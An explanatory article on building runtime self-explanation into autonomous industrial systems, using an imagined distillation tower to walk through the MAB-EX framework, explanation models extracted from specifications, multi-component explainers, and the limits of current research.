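# Building Automatic Explanation into Autonomous Industrial Systems

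## What a machine's explanation is, and who in a plant needs one

An autonomous system is a machine or software system that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. In industry, such systems adjust valves in chemical plants and run the heating and cooling of large buildings. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, reviewed 105 studies and defined self-explainability as a system's ability to generate and output explanations of its behaviour at runtime, that is, while it operates. The field is young, and most of its designs are still concepts. It borrows from control engineering, from explainable AI (research on making the outputs of AI models understandable), and from philosophy and psychology, where scholars have argued for much longer about what an explanation is.

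### A valve closes at night

An imaginary distillation tower separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. The lighter component rises as vapour and leaves at the top, while the heavier one collects at the bottom. Two sources heat the bottom. One is hot waste liquid from a neighbouring unit, which costs nothing, and the other is steam, which the plant pays for. A controller sets the valves on both. At ten past three in the morning, it turns the steam valve down from 40 percent open to 15 percent. The night operator sees the valve move on a screen. No alarm has sounded, the level in the tower is normal, and the operator does not know why the valve moved.

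The controller cut the steam to compensate for an eight-degree rise in twenty minutes in the reading from the thermometer on the waste-heat pipe. At ten past three, nobody in the control room can tell whether the waste liquid really warmed. The neighbouring unit may have raised its output and heated the liquid, in which case cutting the steam was right. But the thermometer may be failing, in which case the tower is now short of heat and the product will go off specification in about an hour.

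The thermometer is a sensor, which measures something, and the valve is an actuator, which changes something. In a control loop, the controller compares a measurement with a target and moves the actuator, which changes the process and therefore the next measurement. Most loops use a short formula that an engineer can read. An alarm alerts the operator when a measurement leaves its normal range. An interlock is a fixed safety rule that blocks or forces an action regardless of the controller's command. On this tower, an interlock shuts off the steam if the pressure climbs too high. The tower has a learned controller, which means its rule for choosing actions was derived from data or trial and error rather than written by an engineer.

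ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, runs a real tower much like this one. Its operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa, which supplied the controller. A reinforcement-learning controller, which learns by trial and error to maximise a score, took over for a 35-day test in early 2022 and has since run the tower for more than four years. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the tower used 40 percent less steam than under manual control. Neither source reports testing how well the operators understood the controller's moves.

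Plants would be hard to explain even without learned controllers. A feedback controller that works well holds a tank's level steady, so the level trend, where an operator might look first, shows no sign of the disturbance. Effects can also be slow to appear. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the European research project EXPLAIN, which ended in 2025, describes pulp mills where a change to the process takes several hours to show its effect. By then the operator has probably made other changes. Units also share heat and material, so a cause may lie in a part of the plant that somebody else is watching. And many plants run around the clock, so nobody can stop the process and replay the moment.

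### The parts of an explanation

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four earlier definitions of explanation and merges them into one. It defines an explanation as a piece of information that contributes to a recipient's understanding of some matter, called the explanandum, in a given context and with a given goal. The recipient represents a target group and has the background knowledge typical of that group.

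On the tower, the explanandum is the closing of the steam valve at ten past three. The recipient is the night operator, who knows distillation well but little about machine learning. The context is a control room where the operator has other units to watch and perhaps an hour before the product suffers. The goal is to decide whether to step in. A process engineer who asks about the same event on Monday, to retrain the controller, needs different information. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a 2019 literature review, concludes that whether a text or diagram is an explanation depends on how it fits the recipient's knowledge, situation and purposes.

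Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, required an explanation to make the recipient understand. Leue and colleagues deliberately chose the weaker word "contributes" because explaining usually takes several exchanges.

They also distinguish the system that explains from the system that needs explaining. In their example, a coffee machine ignores an order, and a phone app later reports that the machine was cleaning itself. A system is self-explainable when the two are the same. Beyer and colleagues use a broader definition that lets a separate component do the explaining and counts it as part of an extended system. The broader definition suits a plant better because the reason for a valve's position may lie in the controller, an interlock or an operator's command, and none of these alone contains the full explanation.

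### Transparency, logs and justifications

People often use "transparency" and "explanation" interchangeably, and the standards do little to separate them. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard from the engineering association IEEE that defines transparency as the transfer of honest, relevant information in a form that is meaningful to the recipient. This is close to an explanation, but in everyday technical use, transparency means only that information is open to inspection. A plant could be transparent in this second sense by publishing every number inside the tower's controller, without helping the night operator understand what the controller is doing.

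A log file raises a similar problem, because it holds the material for an explanation but may count as one only for some readers. Bohlender and Köhl imagine a car's navigation system that leads the driver off the motorway and straight back on again. The system has received a radio message about an accident, which appears in its message log. The log may explain the route to an engineer, but it is too verbose and low-level for an ordinary driver, for whom an accident symbol on the map would do. A raw log does have the advantage of leaving out the system's interpretation of events, which any explanation adds and which Winfield and colleagues note can introduce bias or error. For this reason, the group that drafted P7001 debated whether to require more than a log. An investigator will want both the raw log and an explanation.

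A justification gives reasons why a decision is good. As *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) points out, it need not describe how the system actually reached the decision. "Closing the valve saves steam" would justify closing the valve even if the controller had closed it because of a broken thermometer. Early expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, at first only put their rules into words. Users found this inadequate, so developers added justifications, and researchers argued that these improved adoption. The 2019 review warns that justifications can shift towards persuasion.

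### Who asks, and what they ask

Before a controller runs in the plant, its designers want to know whether it learned the right thing and where it will fail. At ENEOS, engineers checked the controller's actions on a simulator against plant data and their own knowledge of the process. Control Global reports that they went back to training whenever its behaviour was difficult to explain. Explanation was therefore a condition of acceptance, although a loose one, since the article does not describe what satisfied the engineers.

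Operators want to know what the controller is doing, what it will do next and whether they should step in. Engineers call this knowledge of the plant "situation awareness". The EXPLAIN Project tested a forecasting dashboard for a mining process and found that operators preferred an overview of sensor trends to a list of the available models. Comparisons with similar past situations helped them, but the display confused some because it drew the old trends over the current ones. Some operators also understood the band showing the forecast's uncertainty better than others, even though the guidebook treats uncertainty as something they need to see.

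Maintenance staff have the narrower question of whether the fault is in the valve, the thermometer or the controller. The vibration analysts in the same project, who watch machinery for early signs of damage, said that interpreting the source of an anomaly was one of their main difficulties.

Regulators and safety certifiers care less about a single incident than about how the controller behaves in every condition it might meet. According to Winfield and colleagues, they need evidence of how the manufacturer tested the system and, at more demanding levels, the source code and the origin of the training data. Accident investigators need the sequence of events in a particular accident and, ideally, the system's internal decision process before it. Lawyers and expert witnesses then have to interpret what the investigators found.

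The last group is the people who never chose to deal with the system, such as a contractor working near the tower or a family living downwind of it. They ask whether they are in danger and whether the incident will happen again, and usually someone at the plant has to answer. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) makes this point about facility managers, who are legally responsible for safety and comfort and must explain failures to tenants or regulators. The explanation an operator receives should therefore still be clear and correct when it is retold to someone with no training.

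People also seek explanations in different kinds of situations. *Cases for Explainable Software Systems* (Sadeghi, Klös and Vogelsang, 2021) distinguishes four, and the table applies them to the tower.

| Situation | While the system runs? | About | Recipient | Question about the tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No | The system in general | User | How does the controller balance steam against waste heat? |
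| Interaction | Yes | One case | User | Why did the steam valve just close? |
| Debugging | No | One case | Expert | Why did a faulty reading get through? |
| Validation | No | The system in general | Expert | Does the controller behave sensibly in every season? |

They find three sources of confusion in interaction: the system ignores a command, something fails, or the system acts on information the user lacks. The tower's valve is an example of the third. If the operator tried to reopen it and an interlock blocked the command, that would be an example of the first. They also argue that the need for an explanation grows with the complexity and cost of an action and shrinks as the action becomes familiar.

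The scheme's examples come from smart homes, and it fits a plant imperfectly. A control-room operator is both a user and an expert. Debugging often cannot wait for the next shutdown, which may be months away. The table also has no row for a family living downwind, who are neither users nor experts.

### When an explanation is valid

An explanation is valid when it is true of what actually produced the behaviour and answers the question its recipient asked. The first condition concerns faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches the process that produced the behaviour. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language software, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have either quality without the other.

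"The steam valve closed because the controller's output fell from 40 to 15" is a true explanation of what happened in the tower, but it is useless because it only repeats what the operator saw. A ranked list of inputs with a score for each is a less obvious case. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey, discusses a system that monitors factory workers for fatigue. The system's developers used SHAP, a method that scores how much each input contributed to an output, and found that the strongest predictors were the angular velocity of a chest sensor and maximum heart rate. A data scientist can use that result, but the survey objects that people on the factory floor rarely can, because such scores do not translate into anything they should do.

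An explanation can be convincing but false, such as "The controller closed the valve because the product was purer than it needed to be, so steam could be saved." The controller did not act for this reason, but any process engineer would believe it did. The explanation describes something a good controller might do, and it agrees with professional knowledge, which *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) lists as a quality separate from fidelity. If the thermometer is failing, the explanation would lead the operator away from the one instrument that needs checking. The 2020 paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone will act on it. Such explanations are easy to produce, the paper notes, by training a separate text generator on example explanations without tying its sentences to the model's real workings.

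A faithful explanation can also accompany a bad decision. "The controller cut the steam because the waste-heat thermometer rose eight degrees" is accurate even if the thermometer is broken, and it is most useful then, because the operator can check the reading against a second instrument. For this reason, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, separates the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. It adds that more detail can make an explanation more faithful but harder to understand, so a clear explanation may leave out much of the process. The sentence about the thermometer leaves out nearly everything the controller computed, but it is enough for the night operator.

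Leue and colleagues' revised definition is stricter and requires "provably correct" information that measurably improves understanding. They think this is achievable because engineers build systems from models, and correct explanations follow from those models. That may be true of software written to a specification, but it is hard to see how it could be true of a learned controller, which has no such model of its decision rule. Taken literally, the definition would also disqualify almost anything one could report about the tower.

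Both halves of validity, faithfulness and understanding, are difficult to measure. Researchers cannot observe faithfulness directly in a language model, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring it an open problem, because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models. Bohlender and Köhl observe that feeling one has understood is not the same as understanding, and that success at a task is only a rough test, because an engineer who receives the finished fix for a bug can repair it without knowing what was wrong. An operator told only to "reopen the steam valve" can likewise do so without knowing what was wrong.

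### Built-in and after-the-fact explanation

A built-in explanation comes from parts of the system that engineers designed to explain it, using the information the system acts on. An after-the-fact explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished system. This second kind is usually called "post-hoc", which causes confusion because some writers, including Leue and colleagues, use that term for any explanation given after the event. A built-in explainer can also answer questions about past events, such as a fault from the previous night.

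The after-the-fact approach has a strong practical advantage because it requires no changes to the system and no access to its internals. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses it for driving software for this reason. A plant that buys its controller from a supplier may have no other choice. However, the method has to infer causes from outcomes. The same paper notes that computing its causal explanations exactly soon becomes intractable as the number of inputs grows, so it uses a practical algorithm instead, which was tested in two driving simulators.

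The main reason to design explanation in from the start is that it depends on information nobody can reliably reconstruct if the plant never stored it. Suppose an engineer asks the next morning why the steam valve closed. The plant must have kept the thermometer readings that the controller actually used, since hourly averages would hide a twenty-minute climb. The record should also hold both the valve position that the controller requested and the one that the plant applied. These can differ. The ENEOS controller works within rule-based limits, and when a limit takes effect, it is the reason for the valve's final position. The engineer also needs to know which version of the controller was running and whether an interlock or a person intervened.

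The stored information also has to reach the right people. The operator needs a sentence on the screen within minutes, and an investigator needs a record that survives the accident. Bohlender and Köhl reason that a faithful explainer presumably needs deep access to the system's internals, and such access is much easier to design in than to add later. For example, at P7001's fourth level of transparency for accident investigators, a robot's data logger must record both its high-level decisions and the reasons for them. Winfield and colleagues say this requires access to internal processes that a robot's ordinary software interface would not normally expose. Schemes such as the monitor-analyse-build-explain loop start from the same need, and the EU AI Act makes part of it a legal duty for high-risk systems.

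The evidence that built-in explanation works in plants is much weaker than the argument for it. Only 24 of the 105 studies that Beyer and colleagues reviewed met their definition of self-explainability. Most of those concerned traffic or smart environments, and one dealt with an aircraft assembly line. When a controller follows written rules, its logger can copy the rule that applied, but a learned controller may have nothing comparable to copy, however good its logger is. The tower's recorder can store the eight-degree rise and the valve command that followed, but an engineer may still have to apply an after-the-fact method to the record to establish that the rise caused the command.

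## How a running system detects that an explanation is needed and builds it

A recorder on the distillation tower can store every reading and valve command, but the system still has to pick out the event that needs explaining, find its cause in the record and put that cause into words. In *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems*, Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues (2019) divided this work into four stages: Monitor, Analyse, Build and Explain (MAB-EX). They proposed the framework for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a physical process. Several later designs build on it.

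The MAB-EX framework adapts a 2005 IBM design for software that adjusts itself while it runs. IBM's loop monitors the system, analyses whether a change would help, plans the change and executes it. MAB-EX keeps the first two stages but replaces the last two with building and delivering an explanation. The system does not have to adjust itself, so engineers can add the four stages to an existing system as a separate layer.

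### The four stages of MAB-EX

The Monitor stage combines sensor readings, the history of the controller's commands and, where useful, what the users did and which explanations they have already received into a time-stamped record. On the tower, this record would hold the instrument readings, the requested and applied valve positions, and any action by the interlock or the operator. The stage fails if engineers left out a signal that mattered, or if the clocks of two units are out of sync and an effect appears to come before its cause. Instrument faults also cause errors in the record, such as a wrong temperature from a failing thermometer.

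The Analyse stage searches the record for anything that needs explaining, either a question from the operator or unusual behaviour. For unusual behaviour, the software also has to check whether a person caused it, because an operator who has just moved a valve does not need to hear why it moved. Suppose the tower's steam valve normally moves by five percentage points or less. The drop from 40 to 15 percent at ten past three stands out, and the record contains no operator command, so the stage outputs the drop as an event to explain. The stage can fail by missing an event like this one, or by flagging so many that operators stop reading them.

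The Build stage looks for the cause. Blumreiter and colleagues consider it the hardest of the four stages in most cases. It uses an explanation model, a simplified model of the system that links events to the system's reactions. The simplest kind is a tree, with the observed behaviour at the root, possible reasons on the branches, and a condition on each branch that software can check against the record. For the tower, the root might be "steam valve closes", with the branches "interlock tripped", "operator closed it", "a fixed limit overrode the controller" and "controller requested it". The last branch would split again into possible reasons for the request, such as a rise in the waste-heat temperature. At ten past three, the interlock was inactive, the operator had done nothing, and the requested and applied positions were both 15 percent, which rules out the first three branches. The waste-heat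 reading had risen by eight degrees, so the condition for a temperature rise holds. The output is a path through the tree, still in an internal format.

This stage fails outright if the tree has no branch for the real cause. It can also fail, less obviously, when several conditions hold at once. For example, the tower's product may also have been purer than necessary at ten past three. If the tree had a branch for that too, both conditions would be true, and the tree would not show which one led the controller to move the valve. Because the controller is learned, the branches are only someone's guesses about what it responds to.

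The Explain stage puts the path into a form the recipient can use, based on a recipient model that describes what the recipient knows and prefers. The night operator might read: "Steam cut from 40 to 15 percent because the waste-heat temperature reading rose 8 degrees in 20 minutes. No interlock active." The process engineer would also get the controller's version number and the two valve positions. If the recipient is another machine, the output is data. Whether a template or a language model writes the sentence, the wording can introduce an error that the earlier stages avoided. For example, shortening "because the temperature reading rose" to "because the waste heat warmed up" states as fact something the operator needs to check.

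If the operator then asks why the reading rose, the question goes back to the Analyse stage and the process repeats.

Blumreiter and colleagues illustrated the framework with a driver who has to stop before roadworks even though the lane ahead looks free. The reasons are an oncoming car that the driver cannot see yet and an ambulance that has registered for priority. They sketched two ways to build the explanation. The first was a tree like the tower's, an approach taken from earlier work on autonomous underwater vehicles. They report that it gave the operators a more accurate picture of what those vehicles were doing. Such trees need little or no change to the system, but designers have to foresee every event. The second used small executable rules, each annotated with a sentence, that state what the system must do after a given event. Because these rules are executable, software can step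 back through past states to answer a follow-up question, such as why a priority vehicle is registered. It could also run the rules forward to estimate when the driver may pass.

They did not test either version. Leue's bachelor's thesis, *Validation of the MAB-EX Framework through Requirements Analysis and a Case Study* (2025), compared the framework with 77 requirements from the research literature and 21 from a case study of a transport management system. The requirements from the literature covered everything the users needed, but those that MAB-EX explicitly includes did not. The framework is best read as a breakdown of the parts engineers need, which leaves open how to make each part work.

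### Deciding that something needs explaining

A user's question is the simplest trigger for an explanation, and it guarantees that somebody wants the answer. But operators can only ask about what they have noticed. If the night operator is busy with another unit, nobody will ask about the steam valve until the product goes off specification. Explaining everything would avoid this, but Beyer and colleagues warn that people may then overlook what matters. A system that explains without being asked therefore needs a rule for what to leave out.

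Blumreiter and colleagues suggest several signs of a need for explanation that software could look for: irregular sensor data, a sudden change in how the user interacts with the system, and contradictory commands that achieve nothing. An example of the last would be a controller that opened and closed the steam valve every two minutes with no net effect on the tower.

Ziesche, Klös and Glesner, in *Anomaly Detection and Classification to enable Self-Explainability of Autonomous Systems*, present a learned method that first detects anomalous behaviour that needs explaining, then sorts it into a class of cases with similar reasons. It uses classes because there are otherwise too many possible reasons to search. On the tower, if the class were "sensor fault", the Build stage would check the instruments before the control rules. According to Beyer and colleagues, the detector is a recurrent neural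 network, a type of model suited to sequences of data, which its developers trained on a list of known causes.

So far, the two steps have worked together in a proof of concept on a model car. This is little evidence of how they would perform in a plant with thousands of signals, where even a low rate of false alarms would produce a steady stream of unwanted explanations. A classifier trained on a list of causes will also assign a new kind of fault to the closest cause on the list, unless its designers add a "none of these" category.

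Using anomalies as the trigger has a more basic problem. Ziesche and colleagues want a system to explain behaviour that its users did not anticipate, but a detector trained on past data can only measure how far behaviour differs from that data. Behaviour that is unusual in the data is often not what surprises users. If the tower's controller has cut the steam sharply on forty previous nights, the forty-first cut is statistically normal but may still baffle an operator in their first week. A planned shutdown looks highly anomalous, although everybody in the control room expects it. Even to estimate surprise, a detector would need the shift schedule, the maintenance plan and some record of what each operator has seen.

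### Extracting an explanation model from a specification

Drawing an explanation model by hand is slow and requires deep knowledge of the system. Engineers often already have a formal model, which they used to specify the system or prove it safe, but they usually discard it once the system is running. *Towards Self-Explaining Digital Systems* (Drechsler, Lüth and colleagues, 2018) proposed keeping a simplified version in the running system. This version would describe a motor as turning forward at high speed, for instance, and omit the exact values of the signals driving it. A separate layer would watch events and link each one to the earlier events and the part of the specification that caused it.

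Memory limits how far back these chains of cause and effect can go. Drechsler and colleagues suggest cutting off old parts of a chain and storing a summary of the system's state at the cut. The explanation can then include the state that led to an action, but not how the system reached it. They describe a factory robot that builds gearboxes beside a human worker and stops its arms if the worker enters a safety zone. A monitor displays the zones, which is a partial explanation, but the robot cannot yet explain why an arm stopped.

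Schwammberger and Klös (2022), in *From Specification Models to Explanation Models*, worked out how to extract the explanation model when the specification is a timed automaton. This is a diagram of states and transitions with clocks added, and it has these parts:

- Locations are the states the system can be in.
- Clocks all advance at the same rate, and a transition can reset them to zero.
- Transitions lead from one location to another. Each can have a guard, a condition that must hold before the system may take the transition, and actions that the system performs when it does.
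- Invariants are conditions that must hold for as long as the system stays in a location.

The tower's pressure interlock would fit this format. Suppose it has three locations: Normal, High Pressure and Steam Shut. When the pressure exceeds 2 bar, the interlock moves from Normal to High Pressure and resets a clock, *x*. High Pressure has the invariant *x* ≤ 10 seconds, so the interlock cannot stay there longer. If the pressure drops back to 2 bar or less, the interlock returns to Normal. Otherwise it moves to Steam Shut, with the guard *x* ≥ 10 and the action "close steam valve". Together, the invariant and the guard make the valve close after exactly ten seconds of high pressure.

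Software extracts an explanation model by searching backwards from each action for the guards and invariants that allowed it. For "close steam valve", it finds that the clock had reached ten seconds and, before that, the pressure had exceeded 2 bar. These searches produce a set of trees much like the hand-drawn one.

Schwammberger and Klös then refine the model in steps, numbered EM1 to EM5. EM1 is the raw extraction and contains the reasons for everything. EM2 drops branches unrelated to the topic, such as the reasons for a level alarm when the question concerns steam. EM3 drops branches that a given type of recipient does not need. For EM4, an expert adds meaning that the specification lacks, so that "*x* ≥ 10" becomes "the pressure stayed too high for ten seconds". EM5 is specific to one person and changes with use. An experienced operator might hide explanations of familiar events, or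 ask for more detail than the model contains.

Schwammberger and Klös give the example of a self-driving car that must explain a left turn at a junction to its passenger. The specification lets the car abandon the turn if another vehicle's priority number exceeds its own by at least a constant, *s*. That constant means nothing to a passenger, so in EM4 an expert replaces it with the traffic rule it stands for, that emergency vehicles have right of way. Most of the other steps could in principle run automatically, and Schwammberger and Klös argue that adding these meanings takes less work than building the whole model from scratch. They proposed the process but did not implement it.

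The method suits interlocks, sequences and fixed limits, which engineers specify anyway. It is of little use for the tower's learned controller, which has no such specification. On the night in question, an extracted model could prove that the interlock did not close the valve, which is useful, but the operator would still not know why it closed.

### When the model no longer matches the plant

An explanation model describes the system as it was when the model was made. Afterwards, engineers retrain the controller, adjust a limit or replace a valve, and equipment wears. Schwammberger and Klös assume that the system model must, at the start, cover every possible behaviour and represent it accurately. Explanations will have gaps if the model omits some behaviour, and will probably be wrong if it represents behaviour inaccurately.

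The system can at least detect a gap in its explanation model, because the Build stage finds no path that fits the record. Blumreiter and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that makes an emergency manoeuvre in sudden extreme weather that its explanation model does not cover. For such cases, their framework has a Model Learning component that updates the model by machine learning or by asking experts. The explanation then arrives late, or only when the behaviour happens again. An operator with an hour to save a batch cannot wait for that. In the meantime, the system can at best report that no known cause fits and show the readings.

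An outdated model that still produces answers is more dangerous. Suppose engineers retrain the tower's controller to cut steam when the flow of waste liquid rises, instead of responding to the liquid's temperature. Flow and temperature often rise together. When they do, the old tree's temperature condition is still met, so the system reports temperature as the reason for cutting steam. No error message appears, and the explanation is as plausible as it was before the retraining, but it is unfaithful to the new controller and sends the maintenance crew to the wrong instrument.

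The extraction could be repeated after every change, but Schwammberger and Klös point out that doing this while the system runs would require every step to be automatic, and the step that adds meaning may still need an expert. They leave techniques for updating only the affected parts to future work. For now, a plant could take the simpler precaution of storing the controller's version number in the explanation model and withholding explanations when it differs from the running controller's version. It could also replay last week's record through the explanation model and compare the predicted valve movements with the real ones. A mismatch would prove that the model is out of date, but the test could miss an outdated model, because in the example above the old model would predict many of the new controller's movements correctly for the wrong reason.

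Drechsler and colleagues offer a partial remedy for systems with many settings. Their method postpones some of the proofs that a design meets its specification until the system is installed, when most settings are fixed and there are far fewer possibilities to check. In an experiment with one light sensor and one lamp controller, this cut the number of possible states from 2³³ to 2⁹. Some specifications that they could not prove in general at design time took from under a second to seven minutes to prove on a realistic embedded computer. A plant could repeat such proofs whenever somebody changes a setting, but they would not detect a sticking valve because they check a model of the system, not the physical wear on its parts.

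### Behaviour that arises between components

So far the tower's explanation has ended at the temperature reading. The operator wants to know whether the waste liquid warmed up or the thermometer failed, but the tower's controller has no information about that. Part of the answer is in the neighbouring unit, which has its own controller and records.

In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff observes that most research on explainable AI deals with one component at a time, and proposes a way to combine the results. Each component gets its own recorder, which Winikoff calls a black box after the device in aircraft, and its own explainer, because a rule-based planner and an image classifier need different methods of explanation. The user asks questions through a single interface, which passes each one to the right explainer and filters the answers according to what the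 user already knows.

For this to work, the answers must come in parts, so that the user can ask about any one part, and must include references to the other components on which they depend. On the tower, the controller's explainer would report that the waste-heat reading rose and include a reference to the neighbouring unit. If the operator followed that reference, the neighbouring unit's explainer might report that the unit's output had not changed all night. Together, the two answers would give the operator good reason to suspect the thermometer, which neither could do alone.

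Winikoff identifies several unsolved problems. One is how the interface can direct a question to the right component. Labelling each action with the component that chose it works in simple cases, but sometimes no single component is responsible. In Winikoff's example, a car fails to stop for an obstacle because its sensing component rules out braking and its rule component rules out a lane change, leaving its planner to select a collision at reduced speed. Questions about why something did not happen are even harder, because the recorders would have to store options the system did not take, or the explainers would have to rerun the components to find them. Complete records may be very large, and investigators need assurance that nobody has tampered with them. The paper presents an architecture and a list of research questions, but does not implement or test the architecture.

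In *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020), an MIT doctoral thesis, the explanations are mainly for the machine itself. Each subsystem has a monitor that translates the subsystem's output into simple statements and checks them against common-sense rules. It then labels the output reasonable or unreasonable and outputs the reasons in a shared symbolic language. When the subsystems disagree, a component called the synthesiser uses a ranked list of priorities to decide which to trust. Gilpin implemented the highest priority, passenger safety.

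The synthesiser builds an argument tree. The goal at the top is that the passenger is safe. The conditions below it are that the car makes no sudden change of speed or direction and that no nearby object is a threat. An object is a threat if it is large, moving and close, so the second condition holds only if every object lacks at least one of these properties. The tree keeps links from each condition to the statements that support or contradict it, so a person can later ask what the result would have been if one of the statements had been different.

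Gilpin tested this approach on a simulation of the accident of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian. The car's software had classified the pedestrian as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. In the simulation, the vision monitor flagged this sequence as unreasonable. The monitor for the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, reported a large moving object and classed that as reasonable. The synthesiser discounted the vision system, found that the lidar's object violated the safety goal, and recommended that the car slow down and veer. However, Gilpin supplied the changing labels directly and adjusted the lidar data by hand, because the simulator could not show a pedestrian walking with a bicycle. The test therefore shows that the reasoning reaches a sensible conclusion from suitable inputs, but not that the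 system would have received such inputs on the road.

A second test used nuScenes, a dataset of real driving. Gilpin randomly selected about half the objects in each frame and gave them a wrong label or a slightly wrong size, then measured how well the system detected the errors. The table shows averages over ten runs on a set of 18,538 labelled objects.

| How the system handled disagreement | Correct | False positives | False negatives |
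|---|---|---|---|
| Reported every subsystem's errors | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Always preferred one subsystem | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Used the synthesiser with the safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

Resolving disagreements by priority clearly helped to detect errors. But the figures measure only detection, and the thesis offers only sample explanations as evidence that the stated reasons were right. The errors were also artificial, because Gilpin could not find a public dataset of real failures involving several subsystems at once. In a plant, someone would have to write the common-sense rules for every unit and rank the priorities, and that ranking would affect how the system resolves disagreements. Gilpin's four priorities are passenger safety, passengers' sense of safety, passenger comfort, and efficiency, and they include pedestrians only as possible threats to the car.

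### Isolating the assumption that failed

Sometimes every component works as designed, but the result differs from what a person or another machine expected. *Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems* (Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey, 2026), presented at the electronic design conference DATE, describes a method for explaining such differences. Its main example is a wind turbine that receives orders from a wind park's control system. The control system orders normal operation, but the turbine starts adjusting its blades, so the control system needs an explanation.

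The method uses the turbine's own detailed model and the park's simpler model of the turbine, which has only three states (shutdown, reduced speed and normal operation). Both are Mealy machines, which are state machines whose output depends on the current state and input. Anything the state machines leave out goes into a list of assumptions. Some assumptions are fixed, such as the park's order and the requirement that the turbine obey it. Others belong to the turbine and describe its circumstances, such as "the wind speed exceeds the limit" or "the battery is above 10 percent".

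Software then writes out all possible behaviour over a fixed number of steps as one large logical formula, a technique called bounded model checking. A solver checks whether both models and all the assumptions can be true together. If they can, the turbine can behave as the park expects, and nothing needs explaining. If they cannot, the solver returns a set of statements that contradict each other. The algorithm removes the turbine's assumption with the highest weight from this set and tries again, until the contradiction disappears. The removed assumptions are the explanation. Formally, if *T* is the set of the turbine's assumptions, an explanation is a minimal subset *E* whose removal from *T* makes the expected behaviour possible.

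In the turbine case, the algorithm singled out the high wind. The modelled limit of 100 metres per second is far above the speeds at which real turbines shut down, but a realistic number would not change the logic. In another case, a traffic controller told a line of self-driving vehicles to proceed, but one braked. The algorithm singled out the assumption that this vehicle had detected a pedestrian.

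Such an explanation is counterfactual, because it identifies what would have had to be different for the expected behaviour to occur. That suits an operator, who usually has a definite expectation in mind. In the tower example, the operator would expect the steam valve to stay near 40 percent while the level is normal, and the isolated assumption would be the eight-degree rise in the reading. But a contradiction can have more than one solution. Dropping the rule that the turbine adjusts its blades in high wind might restore consistency as well as dropping the assumption of high wind would. Alkhiyami and colleagues acknowledge that there may be several minimal explanations, of which their algorithm returns one. Somebody has to choose the weights, which influence which explanation the recipient sees.

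Speed is the other limitation. The computation took 0.22 seconds with a ten-state model of the turbine, 33 seconds with 24 states and 72 seconds with 31. Adding more vehicles of the same kind increased the time much less, and ten of them took 0.6 seconds. Alkhiyami and colleagues report correct explanations in all these cases, although every case was a model into which they had built the right answer. They consider it infeasible to solve the formulas in real time and plan to compute explanations in advance for problems they can foresee. That would make answers fast, but like hand-drawn trees, it would be limited by what people can foresee. A 72-second wait would be acceptable for the tower's operator, who has perhaps an hour, but a detailed model of a whole plant would have far more than 31 states.

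### How far the field has got

Beyer and colleagues provide the best overview of how much of this exists outside research papers. They searched four digital libraries in April 2025 and found 507 papers. They kept 154 after reading titles, abstracts and keywords, and reviewed the 105 that remained after they read the full texts. Of these, 24 met their definition of self-explainability, and most of those were conceptual.

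Under this definition, an explanation of behaviour must include the important factors behind it, at least one reason for it and the steps that make it up. This excludes methods that only rank inputs by importance and systems that only record events. The explanation can accompany the behaviour, follow shortly afterwards or come from a later investigation, as long as it still serves its purpose.

They also propose a six-level scale modelled on the levels of autonomy for vehicles. Each level includes the abilities of the ones below it.

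| Level | Name | What the system can do | On the tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No explainability | Nothing that meets the definition | The operator only sees the valve move |
| 1 | Explainability | Provides an explanation on request | The operator asks and gets the reason |
| 2 | Self-explainability | Recognises behaviour that needs explaining and explains it unprompted | A message appears when the valve closes |
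| 3 | Target-specific | Adapts explanations to different groups | The operator and the process engineer get different versions |
| 4 | Adaptable | Improves its explanations or elaborates on them in dialogue | The operator can go on to ask why the reading rose |
| 5 | Full | Explains all past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour to everyone relevant | The operator can ask what would happen if the valve reopened |

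Only five working systems in the review reach level 2, including the model-car detector of Ziesche and colleagues, and none exceeds it. Higher levels exist only as concepts or partial prototypes. Beyer and colleagues place the vision behind MAB-EX at level 4 but its implementation far lower, and they describe level 5 as a theoretical extreme.

The scale ranks systems higher if they offer explanations without being asked. A system that answers every question well but never volunteers an explanation stays at level 1, as would Winikoff's architecture if it were built as described. This ranking makes sense for passengers who do not know what to ask, but it is less convincing for a control room, where alarms already alert operators, who may prefer a good answer to another message. A plant that used the levels to choose a system could end up buying one that interrupts its operators unnecessarily.

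The levels also describe what a system can do, not how well it does it. Beyer and colleagues found no accepted standard, formal or informal, for evaluating explanations. Researchers chose measures that seemed to suit their own case, such as readability, similarity to a reference explanation or fidelity to the system. User tests typically compare how people perform a task with and without explanations, but they are slow and expensive, so many researchers used computed scores instead. None of the self-explainability studies examined robustness, which is whether an explanation stays the same when the input changes slightly. On the tower, testing robustness would mean checking whether a half-degree flicker in the thermometer reading can change the stated reason from waste heat to product purity.

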